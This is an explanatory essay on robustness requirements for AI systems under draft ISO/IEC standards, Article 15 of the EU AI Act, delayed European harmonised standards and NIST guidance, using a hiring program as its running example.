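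The draft still defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", but these rules replace that impossible demand with a list. They cover most parts of a reliability target. Their weakness is that the company chooses the threshold and the draft sets no upper limit.

One of the draft's suggested tests swaps neighbouring letters in a text and checks whether the output changes. Suppose company A allows these swaps to change its program's decision on 10% of applications and measures 8%, while company B allows 1% and measures 2%. Company A's program counts as robust and company B's does not, although the swaps change company A's decisions four times as often. Both companies have to justify their thresholds, but a buyer who knows only which program passed would choose the one more affected by typing errors.

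The draft also has a method close to classical reliability. The user sets a "critical probability" and estimates how often random changes break the robustness property. If the estimate is below the critical probability, the system counts as robust. But the draft sets no minimum number of samples and no level of confidence. A company could try 50 random changes, see no failures, estimate the failure rate at zero and claim to meet a limit of one in 1,000. By the 3/n rule, 50 trials without a failure can only support a limit of about 6%.

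The draft's clause on adversarial examples is weaker still. It suggests measuring the error rate under a fixed maximum change to the input, and lists the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent as possible attacks. The fast gradient sign method did far worse than the best attacks in AttackBench. The draft doesn't require an adaptive attack, so a defence that only masks gradients could pass.

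A general standard can't reasonably set a threshold for every use, and IEC 61508 also leaves that choice to each plant's risk assessment. But IEC 61508 defines a common scale, so SIL 2 means the same range of failure rates in a refinery as in a lift. Part 3 has no such scale, so a claim of robustness under it means little without the company's documentation.

The introductions to Parts 2 and 3 cite ISO/IEC 25059, the quality model that places robustness under reliability. Engineers who follow it need a way to derive a failure rate from a robustness score. Part 3 partly helps by calling for data that represent the domain, but it doesn't call for weighting each condition by how often it occurs, as in an operational profile.

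### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act puts most of its obligations on high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and law enforcement. It largely exempts cars and aircraft from these obligations and leaves them to their own approval laws. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. It must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. If the system keeps learning after it is sold, its provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs become training data.

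An inspector can't test a hiring program against the word "appropriate". "As resilient as possible" is no easier to check, since a company could always do more training or testing. The Act partly acknowledges this. Tamponi and colleagues point out that it recognises the lack of benchmarks and measurement methods and tasks the European Commission with encouraging their development. The 2024 text also deals with adversarial examples under cybersecurity, so a European standard on robustness alone may not cover deliberate attacks.

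Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The European Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies, a committee writes a draft, and national standards bodies comment and vote. The Commission then reviews the result. If it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal of the European Union, a provider that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't.

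Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow one has to show compliance another way. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, providers assess their own systems, which makes the standard's wording more important. A weak threshold may therefore go unchallenged until an authority investigates after the system is sold.

EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for the Act, sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, the procedures by which a company controls its own work. It doesn't cover robustness. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the presumption of conformity covers Article 17, on quality management. The seller of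 the hiring program can therefore have that presumption for its procedures but not for the program's robustness.

CEN and CENELEC have also adopted Part 1 of the ISO/IEC series as a European document. European adoption alone doesn't create a presumption of conformity, although Tamponi and colleagues call Part 1 a harmonised standard in one passage. Even if the Commission cited Part 1, a provider would have no requirements in it to follow.

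### The delayed European robustness standard

CEN and CENELEC accepted the Commission's request in May 2023, with a deadline of 30 April 2025. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* lists accuracy and robustness as separate items in the request. The joint committee responsible, JTC 21, chose not to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness with ISO and the IEC, citing the specific European context, according to a newsletter from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2024).

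The plan for robustness has since changed. In May 2025 the committee started a single document on accuracy and robustness, as Part 2 of a wider framework. DIN, the German standards body, describes it on the project page *AI trustworthiness framework* as containing "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular domains. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 2 now covers transparency, and accuracy has moved to Part 4. Robustness has become Part 5, which DIN lists as a project that began on 4 August 2026.

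Part 1 of the framework, on logging, went out for comment in May 2026, and its planned publication date is May 2027, according to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page. The quality management standard took about two and a half months to go from publication to legal effect. On these timelines, the robustness part would have had to go out for comment by mid-September 2026, six weeks after work on it began, to take effect by December 2027. The committee may be able to reuse work from the earlier combined draft, but the schedule is still very tight.

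The obligations for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament adopted its position on a delay on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June, according to the final text from the Council of the EU (2026). Under the resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, the obligations apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. Lawmakers gave the unfinished standards as one reason for the change. The law entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the old deadline.

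The delay gives the committee more time, but the obligations will apply in December 2027 even if the standard isn't ready. In that case, the hiring company will have to defend its own idea of an appropriate level of robustness. Until harmonised standards exist, providers have to rely on informal guidance, such as the non-binding robustness guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA. The guide highlights the planned combined document on accuracy and robustness as an important reference, but the committee has since replaced that plan.

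### The Ombudsman's request

In July 2025, a non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It argued that private organisations were designing potentially far-reaching AI rules and that the Commission had done too little to make the process transparent, inclusive and accountable.

In the European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and that it reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. But she also suggested several ways to encourage more openness. The Ombudsman's announcement of 27 November, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU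 standards for AI* (2026), emphasised this request for openness.

Tamponi and colleagues note that copyright restricts access to standards and that researchers therefore often use other definitions of robustness. ISO charges 67 Swiss francs for the 16-page draft of Part 3. Drafts go out for review, but wider access would make it more likely that someone who studies attacks notices a weak clause before the vote. Openness would also show who had argued for a lenient threshold for a hiring program, though it would not settle what the threshold should be.

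### General or domain-specific standards

Researchers and EU bodies disagree about how detailed these standards should be. In a 2024 report on harmonised standards for the AI Act, the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), says it wants a small number of horizontal requirements that apply across all sectors, with sector-specific provisions only where strictly necessary. It also expects the horizontal requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for providers to apply them to a particular use.

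Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible. They point out that the Commission's standardisation request allows more detail. The request covers risks common to all AI systems, but it also permits domain-specific specifications and requires them where relevant. It calls for verifiable technical specifications and a range of options, with guidance on choosing among them. Tamponi and colleagues conclude that horizontal standards alone can hardly meet the request.

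Their objection is stronger for thresholds than for methods. A general standard could require every provider to report the number of samples behind a failure rate, give a confidence limit, and publish the worst-condition result as well as the average. It could also require an attack by people who have studied the defence. These rules are prescriptive but apply equally to a hiring program and an X-ray network. But no general rule can determine whether it is acceptable for typing errors to change 2% of hiring decisions, because that depends on what happens to the applicants.

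The alternative from Tamponi and colleagues has several layers:

1. Horizontal standards define shared principles and terms, and set minimum requirements for evidence.
2. Domain-specific standards list the perturbations that matter in each domain, with their causes and possible countermeasures. The lists take account of the use, the data and the type of model.
3. A repository, maintained by the European standards bodies, collects current tests, metrics and benchmarks along with their limitations. Providers can share experience and propose new methods.

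The repository would also cover regulatory sandboxes, in which national authorities supervise tests under realistic conditions. For the hiring program, an employment standard might list typing errors, translated CVs and new job titles, and the repository would show which tests for them are up to date. This would apply the questions "robustness of what" and "robustness to what" to one domain at a time, much as sector standards for aircraft and medical devices already do.

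### Superficial compliance

Tamponi and colleagues fear that vague standards will lead providers to comply only superficially. For example, if the Commission cited a standard with rules like those in Part 3, hiring company A could gain a presumption of conformity with its generous threshold, while company B, which has the steadier program, could not.

Superficial compliance is still a prediction, because no robustness standard yet gives a presumption of conformity. Authorities could also challenge a company's thresholds, since it has to justify each one. For example, an authority could ask company A why 10% is acceptable when its competitor aims for 1%. But the authority would first have to find the case, and it would need its own view of what is reasonable. With a domain-specific limit, authorities would not each have to work that out.

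The public plans suggest that the European committee is moving towards general text. According to its 2025 description, the combined document would include a method for adapting its requirements to specific domains. The newer descriptions of the logging, transparency and accuracy parts don't mention such a method, and they say these parts are not specific to any sector. These descriptions are short, so they are weak evidence, and the robustness part may turn out differently.

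### Details that age or conflict

Detailed standards can quickly become outdated. More than three years passed between the acceptance of the Commission's request and the start of a separate part on robustness. A 2023 list of input changes for testing hiring programs might well have included typing errors but missed instructions hidden in a CV to manipulate a language model. Even the general text of Part 3 names an early, weak attack as a way to measure robustness. If a binding standard had required testing with that attack, providers could have passed with defences that researchers had broken long before.

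The repository is meant to solve this problem, since the standards bodies could update it faster than a standard. But its entries would be for information only, and only a standard cited in the Official Journal gives a presumption of conformity. A company would therefore have legal protection if it ran an outdated test from the cited standard, but not if it ran only a better test from the repository. To fix this, the standard could require providers to check the repository and justify any decision to use a weaker test.

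The repository would also need people to maintain it. RobustML ran short of volunteers, and companies have even less reason to report that their own products failed a test. They may prefer to propose tests they pass. Tamponi and colleagues make the standards bodies responsible for the repository but don't explain who would pay for the work or check the entries.

They also call for an "exhaustive" list of perturbations for each domain, although they admit that identifying every risk is unrealistic and that the environment can introduce unpredictable ones. Even the long catalogue of computer-vision hazards can't include hazards nobody has thought of. A list works better as a minimum, with a duty to look for further risks, than as a complete definition of what a system must withstand.

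Domain standards could also fragment the rules. A company that uses the same language model to rank job applicants and grade school essays would have to follow two domain standards. Different thresholds would be reasonable, since the harm from an error differs, but different definitions of failure or test formats would add work without making either product safer. Tamponi and colleagues argue that domain standards won't fragment the rules if they all build on the same horizontal standards. That depends on good coordination, which is hard even within one organisation, as ISO's conflicting definitions show.

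Nobody has tried the layered proposal. Its main support is the comparison of two medical networks, which shows that different uses need different tests but not that a standards body could keep dozens of lists up to date. A trial in one domain, such as hiring, would show how much work the lists take and whether two independent testers using the same list reach the same verdict.

### The American approach

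The United States relies more on voluntary guidance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, worked with public and private organisations on a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Tamponi and colleagues also describe a NIST programme that develops ways to measure robustness and performance in areas such as language, vision and robotics. The programme resembles part of the repository they propose, but NIST doesn't collect the methods in one central place.

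NIST can revise its voluntary guidance without changing anyone's legal obligations, so outdated details do less harm. However, following its framework does not give a company a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. An American company that sells a hiring program in Europe can use NIST's methods to produce evidence, but it must still show that the program's robustness is appropriate under Article 15.
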